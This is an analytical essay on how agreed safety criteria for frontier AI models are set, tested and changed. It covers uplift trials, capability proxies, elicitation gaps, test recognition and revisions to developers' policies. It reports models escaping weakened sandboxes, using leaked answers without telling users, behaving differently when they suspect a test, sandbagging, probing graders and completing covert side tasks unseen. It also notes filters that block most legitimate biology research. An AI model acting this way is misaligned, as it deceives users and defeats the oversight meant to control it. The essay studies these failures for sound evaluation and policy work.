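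A regulator could test fairly cheaply whether predefined criteria make reviewers agree more often. It could give the same safety case to several review teams working separately, with half using criteria fixed in advance and half choosing their own. It could then compare how often the teams in each half agree on each claim and on the whole case. Testing whether the reviewers are right would require safety cases with known flaws planted in them.

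### Two camps and a list of future observations

The most direct test of whether agreed observations would settle disputes about AI addressed a much larger question than whether to release one model. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute, reports an adversarial collaboration in which 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics worked together to find out why they disagreed. Weeks of discussion barely changed either group's estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. By the end, the median estimate was 20% in the concerned group and 0.12% among the sceptics.

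The organisers then looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would bring the groups closer together, that could be settled by 2030. For each one, participants estimated how likely the event was and what they would believe about the risk if it did or didn't happen. The organisers used these estimates to calculate how much the gap between the groups should be expected to shrink.

One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer was expected to close about 5% of the gap, or about one point on a difference of 20 percentage points.

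Results on a criterion that both sides accept often shift their views in the same direction. If METR found this ability, both the sceptics and the concerned group would worry more. If METR looked for years and found nothing, both would worry less. The groups also wanted different evidence. The concerned group cared most about progress in aligning AI, while the sceptics cared most about demonstrations of harmful behaviour and the development of lethal technologies.

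Much of the disagreement concerned what would happen well after 2030. When the organisers asked about a wider range of very bad outcomes over the next 1,000 years, the medians were 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. The groups were therefore much closer on whether AI might eventually cause very bad outcomes than on whether it would do so this century.

The 5% figure is a poor guide to disputes about one model. The sample was small, and the organisers chose people with opposing views. The estimates date from 2023 and predate most of the evidence now available. They also concerned whether humanity will survive until 2100, whereas a regulator deciding on a release needs to know what a model could do over the next few months. On that narrower question, a test result can reduce disagreement by far more than 5%. In the Anthropic case, METR's assessment changed several people's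 minds about the current speed of progress, but their forecasts for the years ahead remained far apart.

The institute later checked whether the accuracy of earlier predictions could show which camp to trust more. Its 2025 report *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts from 2022 and found that both experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) had underestimated AI progress. The experts gave an 8.6% chance that an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the superforecasters gave 2.3%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. But across the tournament, participants' accuracy on near-term questions had no clear relation to how much long-term risk they expected.

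## Why can a model pass the agreed test and still be unsafe?

In most tests of dangerous ability, a model passes by scoring low. If it can't solve the hacking exercises or answer the virology questions, its developer concludes that it can't help an attacker much. But even when the pass mark was agreed in advance, a low score can also mean that the test didn't cover what an attacker needs, that the evaluators failed to bring out the model's full ability, or that the model deliberately underperformed.

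### What a capability test can rule out

A proxy test should be easier than the dangerous task it stands in for. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) specifies that a model that can't do the proxy task must also be unable to do the dangerous one. If that holds, a model that gets textbook virology wrong won't be able to guide anyone through making a virus. Getting it right is much less informative, because many harmless models also know the textbook.

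Failing a proxy task can be much stronger evidence about whether a model is dangerous than succeeding at it. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, and that 99% of dangerous models and 60% of safe ones can do the task. The chance of danger falls to 0.6% if the model can't do it, but rises only to 29% if it can. If models improve so that 98% of safe ones can also do the task, a success leaves the estimate almost unchanged, at about 20%.

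Biology test scores can leave it unclear whether a model is dangerous. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with stricter and looser safeguards. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable. It scored 0.58 on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of practical laboratory problems on which experts average 0.22. Anthropic still found it hard to say whether the model could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It concluded that the model "may cross" this threshold and applied safeguards as if it had.

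Anthropic acted because its tests could no longer show that the model was safe, although nobody had shown that it was dangerous. OpenAI extended its monitoring of Astra in August for the same reason. The burden of proof therefore shifts to the developer as models improve. When a model fails the easy tests, anyone who wants more precautions has to justify them. Once it succeeds at them, a developer that wants to avoid precautions has to run harder and slower tests that look more like the harm itself, and at some point building the safeguards is less work.

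That seems the right default for severe harms, but it can hinder legitimate research. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the filters on the general-access version of Anthropic's latest model block most biology research tasks. Most people who ask about biology research are presumably doing such research themselves.

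Developers also apply the rule unevenly. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic estimated that its AI progress had sped up by a factor of 1.88, with a 95% interval of 1.62 to 2.28, against a threshold of 2. Mowshowitz points out that 32 of 100 refits of the data gave a factor of 2 or more. Anthropic judged that this model had not crossed the threshold, but decided almost immediately afterwards that future models would. Under the rule it uses for known biological weapons, the 32 refits would have been enough to treat the threshold as crossed.

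### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The best evidence on how well biology tests track what people can do in a laboratory comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that model the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they used does not cause disease. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to pick.

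The main outcome, which the researchers had registered beforehand, was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each came from.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (not quite significant, p = 0.059) |
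| A "typical" task, estimated by pooling all the tasks | | | 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) |

The AI group also got further through the procedures, with a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The pooled estimate deserves some caution because the researchers planned it only after seeing how few people had finished.

Whether these models would have passed depends on the wording of the criterion. They pass if it is "no statistically significant uplift", but fail on the same data if it is "the upper end of the interval must be below 2". The trial was too small to distinguish no uplift from a large one. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. With the actual completion rates, they calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

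Under the first wording, a developer can therefore improve its chance of passing by recruiting fewer people, because a smaller trial is less likely to produce a significant result. Under the second, uncertainty in the result counts against the developer.

For its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI developer Reflection asked novices to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, and compared the help they got from its Beam model with the help they got from Kimi K3, another company's model. Experts' rubrics covered 14 things a workable plan should contain, but nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Reflection acknowledged that its sample was small and contained a significant outlier, but still concluded that neither model offers material uplift. A trial with those problems can't establish that conclusion, only that Reflection didn't find an uplift.

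### What the benchmarks had suggested

Before the trial, written tests had suggested a much larger effect. A leading model of the same generation had beaten 94% of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices worked on hard biology problems at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat the experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline.

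Models of about the same age made novices roughly four times as accurate on desk-based tasks and perhaps 1.4 times as successful in laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against directly comparing uplift figures from written, computer-based and laboratory studies, and accuracy and completed experiments are indeed different quantities. But a developer that uses a written test as a proxy for laboratory success is making that comparison, usually without a laboratory figure to check it against. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 uses the term "evaluation gap" for the general problem that results before release don't reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice.

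Hong and colleagues suggest two explanations. The first is that benchmark questions are written in experts' language, while a novice may not know what to ask and may not notice a wrong answer. The second is that the participants may have used the models badly. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that models working alone often beat novices who used them.

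Neither explanation is reassuring about later models. The trial used mid-2025 models without their safety filters. At the start, participants could choose among Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5, and several OpenAI models, including o3 and GPT-4.5. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out while participants were still in the laboratory, and Anthropic alone has since released several generations of models. In the DNA assembly task, the models often recommended wrong sequences and materials, which is the sort of mistake better models stop making. People are also getting more practice with AI. Hong and colleagues say their result may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

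The trial was also easier than a real attack because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't need to obtain materials or join the steps into one project. Absolute completion rates would therefore probably be lower in real attempts, but we can't infer from these differences whether the ratio would rise or fall.

The usual remedy for a doubtful proxy is to check it periodically against a measure closer to the harm. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends measuring separately how much AI helps people find information, plan experiments, solve problems, carry out physical work and recover from failure, and reporting the results by level of expertise. A developer could then see where a written test stops predicting success. Laboratory trials are too slow to run on every model, but one every year or two would at least show whether the gap between written test results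 and practical success is closing.

Sometimes a developer has to give up on a proxy. Anthropic has long tested whether its models can design DNA fragments that get past the checks DNA-synthesis companies run on orders. It now plans to drop the test because the automatic grader may reject designs that could work and accept designs that would not produce a functioning virus. Mythos 5.1 met every criterion for only one of ten pathogens, but this result offers limited reassurance because the grader may have rejected workable designs.

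### Evaluators who find less than an attacker would

A capable model can also do badly on a test because the testers didn't bring out its full ability. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) report in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of one type of software flaw in a benchmark. Project Naptime then gave the same model better *scaffolding*, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a problem in steps. With it, the model exploited 71% of these flaws on the first attempt, and all of them when it could try several times.

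In the earlier example of a safety margin under the EU Code, the developer subtracted 12 points to allow for better tools and testers. In this case, the first testers would have needed a margin of at least 66 points. The case dates from 2024. Barnett and Thiergart thought future models might depend less on scaffolding, but called this prediction very uncertain.

For misuse, evaluators only have to get more out of the model than attackers will, which is easier than finding the limit of what it can do. It helps to have access that attackers lack, such as a version of the model that doesn't refuse, or permission to fine-tune it. Evaluators can probably outdo amateurs, but outdoing a government is much harder. If someone steals or publishes the model's weights, evaluators lose their advantage over everyone.

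Outside evaluators often don't have these advantages in the first place. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They sort access to a model into three kinds:

- black-box, where evaluators send prompts and read the answers
- grey-box, where they also see some internal data, such as the probabilities behind each word
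- white-box, where they can inspect everything and fine-tune the model

With more access and time, evaluators should miss fewer dangers, though this takes some staff time and carries some risk of leaks. The EU Code calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. Charnock and colleagues would reserve the deepest access for models that are a step change, or whose release depends on the result.

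A criterion can partly address this by specifying effort as well as a score. It could require two teams to work separately for a minimum number of weeks, using fine-tuning, and treat the test as unfinished if their scores differ by more than an agreed amount. One hurried team could not then produce a pass on its own, though both teams could still overlook the same technique.

### Models that recognise the test

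A model that can tell a test from real use may behave differently in the two. It could sandbag (deliberately underperform) on a test of ability, or behave better in a test of conduct than it would in real use.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well 12 models can tell the difference. They collected 746 records of models at work, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked each model up to five questions about every record, such as whether it came from a benchmark. The result is a number called AUROC, which is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen test record a higher "this is a test" score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each of the three commercial families the newest model did best:

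| Developer | Oldest model tested | Newest model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| OpenAI | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Google | 0.76 | 0.87 |

These scores measure what models can recognise when asked directly, so they don't show whether a model would consider the question unprompted. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on recognition, provided that the models answer honestly, which nobody has tested. The scores also depend on the questions. Using a fixed set lowered some models' scores by up to 0.08, more than the difference between OpenAI's oldest and newest models in the study. All the models also tended to judge records written by Claude models as more lifelike. A pass mark based on these scores would therefore have to specify both the questions and the records.

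Newer models seem even more likely to treat a situation as a possible test. Help Net Security reports that the outputs of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 mentioned a possible evaluation more often than those of any other recent Claude model, and that Anthropic thinks this makes the two models' behaviour in real use harder to predict.

An overall result that looks excellent can hide a high rate of unsafe behavior when the model doesn't suspect a test. The same article reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in 3.1% of more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which it could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5.1 did so in 21%, and Mythos 5 in 39%. If Mythos 5.2 had suspected a test in 90% of the scenarios and never escaped in those, it would have escaped in 31% of the rest, which is the rate that would matter in real use. Nothing suggests that the true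 split is this bad, but the overall rate can't rule it out. A developer could settle the matter by reporting separate rates for scenarios where the model did and didn't suspect a test.

There is some direct evidence that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. In 2025, Anthropic researchers suppressed internal patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that became active in test-like situations. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that the model then mentioned being tested much less and, in some cases, misbehaved more. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so only part of its improvement came from recognising tests.

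Li and colleagues point out that a model that recognises a test may also behave badly, because it thinks its actions there have no consequences. In the system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes translating the model's internal activity into text and finding cases where the model believed it was being tested, didn't mention it, and behaved well. In other cases, the model thought the environment was fake and took an unauthorised action, though this doesn't show that the belief caused the action. If recognising a test can make results better or worse, a developer can't correct for it by moving the pass mark in one direction.

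Criteria can account for test recognition in several ways. Li and colleagues want developers to publish a recognition score beside each test result. A stricter rule could require developers to repeat the test with recognition suppressed, or compare the result with monitored real use, and to discard the result if the two differ by more than an agreed amount. OpenAI's September guidelines would even block a training run in which the model recognises tests too often. But a developer can meet a limit on how often the model says it suspects a test by training it not to say so. Any limit on recognition should therefore use a measure that doesn't depend on what the model writes.

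Fine-tuning is a partial remedy for sandbagging because it can bring out an ability that the model is hiding. Barnett and Thiergart point out that this works only where people have examples to train on, so it can't bring out a kind of attack that no human has invented. Anthropic found no sandbagging when it monitored Mythos 5.1, but a version trained without refusals still refused or underperformed on a small share of biology tasks. Anthropic doesn't think this changed its conclusions.

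### Saturated and leaked tests

When a model gets nearly everything right, the test is saturated and can't distinguish it from a much stronger model. Mowshowitz counts ExploitBench, the hacking test on which Astra had scored 100%, as essentially saturated for Mythos 5.2 too. In his July review of another Anthropic model, *Claude Opus 5*, he complained that the company's autonomy tests were "fully saturated" and that the company was relying on "vibes".

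A top score on a saturated test should at least serve as a warning, since it gives no evidence that the model is weak. Whether it does depends on how the developer interprets the score. For example, Anthropic tests whether a model can run an online influence campaign by itself. The version of Mythos 5.1 without refusals scored in the range Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation, but Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test seemed saturated and used simulated people as targets.

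Both reasons are fair criticisms of the test, but the developer could have raised them before the model took it. If a score below the line counts as reassuring and a score above it counts as inconclusive, no result can trigger a response. A developer can avoid this by writing down in advance what a saturated result will mean. For a severe harm, it is sensible to treat the model as having reached the threshold until a better test shows otherwise. Mowshowitz makes much the same request about biology, asking what higher number would have changed Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.2.

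A model that has seen the scenarios in a test of conduct during training may look safer than it is. If it has instead seen the answers to a test of dangerous ability, it will look more dangerous than it is, which at worst leads to unnecessary safeguards. Leaked test questions can also distort trials with people. A few of Zhang and colleagues' participants found questions from two public benchmarks posted in full online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on one of the benchmarks early. When someone in the internet-only group finds an answer this way, AI looks less helpful than it was.

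A test can also contain its own answers. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 coding tasks whose solutions were in files it could reach, such as a later release of the same software. By Anthropic's measure, 70.1% of the time the model used the leaked answer without telling the user. An evaluator who didn't know about the leak would have credited the model with solving the problem.

Keeping the test questions private and replacing them regularly helps with both problems. It also makes it harder to compare this year's model with last year's, so a developer needs to run the old and new tests side by side at least once.

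### A different system after release

A test result applies to one version of a model with certain tools and safeguards. GPT-4 Turbo went from 5% to 71% without any change to the model, because someone built better software around it. Hong and colleagues mention Biomni Lab, a biology system released since their trial that makes fewer errors in analysing genetic sequences. Such errors were part of what held back their participants. A model that was little help to a novice in 2025 might be more help inside such a system, without any new training.

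Fine-tuning after release can make a model that passed the test unsafe, especially if anyone can download the weights. In that case, a test of refusals is nearly useless as a criterion because users can train the refusals away. The developer has to base the safety case on what the model can do without them.

Even a safeguard can turn the system into one the developer hasn't tested. When Fable 5.1's filters block a request, an older Claude model answers instead. Anthropic reran its behaviour tests with this fallback and found slightly worse results on several measures, because the older model is less well aligned. The older model is also less capable, so the combined system may well be safer overall. But Anthropic couldn't have found the worse results by testing the new model alone. A criterion should therefore specify the whole configuration, including tools and fallbacks, and which changes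 void the result.

### When the score becomes the target

The economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. Setting a pass mark can make a safety test less reliable in the same way, because both the developer and the model have something to gain from a good score.

A developer can lower a dangerous score honestly. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic deliberately didn't train Opus 5 on hacking tasks, which left it weaker than Mythos 5 at chaining attacks. If the model is really less capable, the criterion has worked as intended. Mowshowitz also thinks it plausible that Anthropic weakened Mythos 5.2 at AI research to stay below the factor of two, since METR had tested an earlier version that was better at it. This is speculation, and even if he is right, it matters whether the company reduced the ability itself or only the part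 that the index measures.

Models can also optimize for the score. Training rewards them for outputs that graders score highly, which creates an incentive to learn about graders. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 internally represented a simulated emotional-support conversation as a graded evaluation, although neither the prompts nor the model's replies mentioned grading. In a July 2026 cybersecurity evaluation, AI agents tried to find out how their evaluators would score them.

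The best protection is probably a second test that neither the developer's training team nor the model has seen. If scores improve on the known test but not on the second one, the developer has mostly learned to pass the known test. Comparing the scores takes little work, and an outside body could keep the second test's questions secret.

### Declaring the assumptions behind a test

Each of these failures breaks an assumption that somebody made when they accepted the score. Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, want regulators to require developers to list and justify such assumptions. Outside experts would review the justifications. Development would have to stop if the tests revealed too much danger or if the experts found the justifications inadequate.

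Passing the test is good evidence that an existing model is safe only if three main assumptions hold: the evaluators have thought of every relevant way the model could cause harm, the proxy tasks are valid, and elicitation was good enough. Forecasts about future models need further assumptions, including that warning signs will appear early enough before the dangerous ability does.

Anthropic's higher biology threshold is a good test case because the company still argues that its models are too weak to cross it. A model crosses the threshold if it can replace the scarce experts a well-resourced team would need to develop a *new* biological or chemical weapon. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 could not, citing its poor judgement and lack of original ideas.

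| Assumption | Support in the system card | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluators considered the ways the model could help | Specialists examined the whole path to a weapon | The threshold counts replacing an expert, so a model that greatly speeds up a team of experts might not reach it |
| A model that falls short in these exercises would fall short in a real project | No expert gave it the top score for uplift, "world-leading expert" | In a crop-disease exercise, graders couldn't reliably tell general biologists using the model from specialists using it |
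| Elicitation was good enough | Testers mostly used a version without refusals, with search and research tools | It was an earlier version, and the crop-disease teams had only 16 hours |
| There will be a warning before a later model crosses | Gains over the previous models were modest | Anthropic has not stated which result would count as crossing |

The exercise in the second row paired biologists with people skilled at using AI, and the best team of generalists beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic concluded that the model largely closes the expertise gap in this scenario, with specialists keeping a modest edge. The evidence is thin because there were only five teams and the task was defensive, but it points towards the model crossing the threshold. A reviewer with this table would know to ask about that result first, which they would not know from the conclusion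 alone that the model does not cross the threshold.

Barnett and Thiergart largely accept the objection that nobody can check some of these assumptions. They think developers might be able to justify the assumptions about misuse if they did much more work than they do now. They see no way at present to justify the assumptions about a model that acts on its own against its developer's wishes, because the model could notice routes to harm that no human has considered, or hide what it can do. They want assumptions about high-risk systems to hold "with very high probability", a rule that would stop frontier development today if taken literally.

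People who expect catastrophe will regard that as the correct answer. But a standard that no developer can meet gives none of them a reason to improve their tests, which is awkward for a regulator. Experts under pressure to let development continue might also start to accept justifications that mean very little, as the people who signed off the Nimrod safety case did.

The objection is much weaker against declaring assumptions than against halting over them. Anyone deciding on a release needs to know which assumptions can't be checked. A milder rule could require developers to state, before testing, what observation would show each assumption to be false. If no observation could, the developer could not rest the safety case on that assumption alone. For instance, a developer that can't show the model isn't sandbagging would have to treat it as capable and rely on safeguards.

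Safeguards can compensate for an unreliable test only if they don't depend on the same assumption as the test. Monitoring partly does, since a model that can sandbag may also be able to evade monitors. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 to be among its most capable models at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and at completing covert side tasks without detection, though it considers this only weak evidence that the model is harder to monitor. If later models get much better at both, developers' arguments from testing and monitoring will be liable to fail together, and Barnett and Thiergart's stricter rule will be harder to dismiss.

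## When may agreed criteria be changed?

A developer has to replace a test if the questions have leaked or its models now all score 100%. A rule against changing criteria would keep the bad test in force. But a developer that can change a criterion whenever it likes hasn't committed itself to much, and it will be most tempted to change one when a finished model has just failed. The question comes up often. Anthropic, for example, issued version 3.0 of its safety policy on 24 February 2026 and had revised it four times by 8 July, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

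### Corrections and relaxations

A change to a criterion is a correction if it makes the criterion measure the danger more accurately, for example by replacing a leaked test or fixing a mistake about how attackers work. It is a relaxation if it accepts more danger because the old criterion has become hard to meet. Developers can give the same reasons for both, so outsiders need other evidence to tell them apart.

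Timing is the easiest thing to check. A change that a developer proposed a year before any model came near the threshold deserves more trust than the same change made the week before a launch. The source of the evidence against the old criterion also matters. The FDA withdrew its agreement with Amarin because of trials of other drugs, and such trials are much better evidence of a bad measure than an unwelcome result for the product under review. Outsiders can also ask whether the new test is at least as demanding as the old one, and whether the current model would pass both.

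A company's record over many changes can also suggest a bias toward loosening criteria. If corrections were equally likely to tighten or loosen a criterion, the chance that at least nine out of ten would loosen it would be about 1%. This comparison is a little unfair to a company that started out cautious, which should expect to loosen some criteria as it learns more.

Anthropic's revision of October 2024 is hard to classify even with this evidence. The first version of its policy required tests every three months, with a buffer for a sixfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms). Anthropic admitted in its log of policy changes that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had not designed the tests in one area to establish the buffer. The new version extended the interval to six months and dropped the sixfold figure without replacing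 it with another number. Anthropic explained that the short interval led to rushed tests and that nobody could yet predict the right buffer. Both reasons are plausible, and the company disclosed the lapses itself, but it loosened both requirements just after failing to meet them.

In the same revision, Anthropic replaced prespecified tests with an argument, made separately for each model, that it was far enough from the threshold. Anthropic said that fixed tests could miss new risks or be too strict, and that its best tests changed too often for its board to approve them in advance. This is a serious objection to writing tests into a policy meant to last for years, but a weaker objection to naming one model's tests in a separate document a few weeks before running them.

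### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind changed

The most important changes of 2025 and 2026 came when a model was near the relevant threshold or soon would be. The table compares the current policies with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) and with OpenAI's old release limit, as reported by Fortune (2025).

| Change | Before | After | Stated reason | How close a model was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
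| OpenAI, April 2025: release limit | No release above "medium risk" | OpenAI may release a High model once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Safety will depend increasingly on real-world safeguards | OpenAI's models were approaching High in biology by June 2025 |
| OpenAI, April 2025: persuasion | A tracked risk, with its own Critical level | OpenAI handles it outside the framework, through usage rules and investigations of misuse | It does not meet the framework's conditions | OpenAI had rated several recent models "medium", the highest rating it could release |
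| Anthropic, May 2025: model theft | The security standard left out only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | It leaves out all sophisticated insiders and all those compromised by a state | Such insiders add little to the risks that the standard addresses | Anthropic first applied the standard that month |
| Anthropic, February 2026: pausing | No training or deployment unless safeguards keep risk "below acceptable levels" | Plans for the company, and stricter recommendations for the industry that it "cannot commit" to follow alone | Unclear thresholds, slow governments and competition | Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had said the AI research threshold was getting harder to rule out |
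| Anthropic, July 2026: automated research | Unclear whether the threshold covered AI that only offset a slowdown in progress | It does not | The threshold should capture progress that keeps accelerating | METR thinks it plausible that models had crossed the threshold by 15 July, a week later |

OpenAI's new release limit was a smaller change than it looks, because the old rating already took safeguards into account. A model with dangerous abilities could qualify as medium if its protections were good enough. Removing persuasion from the risks OpenAI tracks was a larger change. The old Critical level for persuasion described content that could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepts that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion but doesn't think this excuses OpenAI from tracking it. Other organisations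 also disagreed with OpenAI about the threat. The EU Code names large-scale manipulation as one of its four risks, and Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion.

Anthropic's change to its security standard has a better argument behind it. The main danger was that many people would get access to an unguarded model. Anthropic considered this more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft, and few employees could steal the model. That reasoning would apply to any model of similar ability, which suggests that the change was a correction. But Anthropic narrowed the standard in the month it first had to meet it. It could have published the argument a year earlier, when no release depended on it.

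The February 2026 rewrite relaxed Anthropic's policy, and the company came close to saying so. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the original policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic (2026) explained the change by saying that one company might be unable to meet some of the higher requirements, not by arguing that pausing had become unnecessary for safety. It said the strictest level of security in a RAND report, for example, was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Firstpost reports that the company also cited "heightened competition".

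Anthropic wrote that it could have defined the higher levels so that compliance was easy, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. Relaxing the policy openly is better, because outsiders can see what they have lost. Mowshowitz reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered every developer's safety commitments worthless. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled Anthropic employees saying that the policy might change as the company learned more, but never that it depended on competitors adopting similar ones. The criticism is fair, because readers in 2023 could have expected Anthropic to revise the policy if it learned that a test was bad, but the company could have written a condition about competitors into the first version.

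The timing of the July change to the automated-research threshold looks suspicious. The change ruled out one way of crossing the threshold a week before the date by which METR thinks models may already have crossed it, and crossing it means Anthropic must obtain an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report. But Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic lean towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by 15 July. Anthropic also declared the revised threshold met in November, which a company trying to avoid the consequences would have been unlikely to do.

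Google DeepMind revised its Frontier Safety Framework twice in 2025. The February version said that the company's adoption of some protections might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. In the following months, Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview reached the early warning level for cyberattacks. The September version was mostly stricter. It added a manipulation threshold and extended safety case reviews to some large internal deployments.

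### When a rival releases a less protected model

A marginal-risk clause lets a developer relax its safeguards if a rival has released a comparable model without them. OpenAI added one in April 2025. Before using it, the company must confirm that the risk landscape has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it does not "meaningfully increase" the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "more protective". According to Fortune, the clause could apply even to a model at the Critical level. OpenAI did not use the clause to justify releasing Astra.

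Anthropic has no list of protections it may drop, but it can use marginal risk to justify going ahead when the risk from the whole industry is high. It must then publish a comparison with competitors, the benefits of continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If it relies heavily on this argument, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report. Otherwise, only the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy need to approve it.

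The case for such clauses is that safeguards do less good when attackers can use other models. Suppose a developer's filters would stop 100 attacks a year, but 90 of the attackers could switch to a rival's unprotected model and do just as well. The filters then prevent only 10 attacks, while still blocking legitimate researchers. Anthropic argues more broadly that if careful developers pause and others don't, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful ones lose the chance to do safety research on the best models.

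The main objection is that each release raises the baseline risk against which the next one is measured. If "meaningfully" allows each release to add 10% to the existing risk, eight successive releases will more than double it, even though every developer complied. A developer could prevent this by measuring from a fixed date, as OpenAI does with its 2021 baseline for biology, or by capping the total increase since the clause was first used.

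The substitution argument also doesn't work for every danger. An attacker needs only one unprotected model, so a second one may add little risk. But if two companies each run a model that might escape its developer's control, the second model creates an additional chance of an escape. A rival's carelessness with a misaligned model is therefore no reason for a developer to be careless with its own.

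Even for misuse, the figure of 90 attackers in the example holds only while the rival's model stays available and unprotected. If the rival adds filters or withdraws the model, the first developer's safeguards matter as much as they did before. A marginal-risk clause should therefore expire when the rival's model is no longer a substitute. Published weights are the exception, because nobody can withdraw them.

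Digital Magazin reports that, at the Signatory Taskforce meeting of 17 July 2026, the EU's AI Office said developers may use marginal-risk clauses only in exceptional circumstances and must meet strict requirements on evidence and procedure. Pointing to a competitor isn't enough. But the Office had not yet settled on a method for deciding whether a rival's model is less safe, which is difficult for a developer to judge if it can't inspect the rival's safeguards. Until the Office chooses a method, developers will argue over the meaning of "comparable" as well as "exceptional".

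### Rules for amending a criterion

The simplest protection is to freeze the criteria for each model before testing starts. The developer can still improve its policy, but the improvements apply to the next model. OpenAI did something like this with Astra. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that by 18 August the company had decided that its framework, mostly dating from 2023, no longer fitted its systems. Two weeks later it still judged Astra under that framework, although it chose the safeguards for a Critical model only when it needed them.

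Freezing the criteria works less well if the developer has been testing the model throughout training, because it may already know roughly how the model will score. Freezing them before the main training run would solve this, but the developer would have to use older tests. Some of those tests will break in the meantime, as ExploitBench did with Astra. The frozen document should therefore specify that a broken test doesn't count as a pass, and that the developer must replace it with one at least as hard.

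A second design lets developers tighten a criterion at any time but loosen it only before they have seen results. In August OpenAI made extra monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs, which takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the runs being monitored. Making OpenAI wait for the next model would have made no sense. However, some changes are neither clearly tighter nor clearly looser. For example, a new set of hacking exercises may be harder for one model and easier for another. The developer can then run both versions on the current model and act on the more worrying result. The safety report for GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, 2026) provides data for such a comparison. When the company updated some of its alignment tests after release, it added Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix.

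This one-way rule may also make developers start with lax criteria, because they know that tightening them later is easier than loosening them. A gentler option is a notice period, which would let the developer loosen a criterion between models, but only after publishing the proposal and waiting, say, 60 days for objections. Anthropic currently has to publish a new version of its policy no later than the day it takes effect. Readers of version 3.0 pointed out that its research threshold could refer either to faster AI progress or to more productive researchers, and Anthropic corrected the wording five weeks later. With such a notice period, readers could have raised this before the policy took effect.

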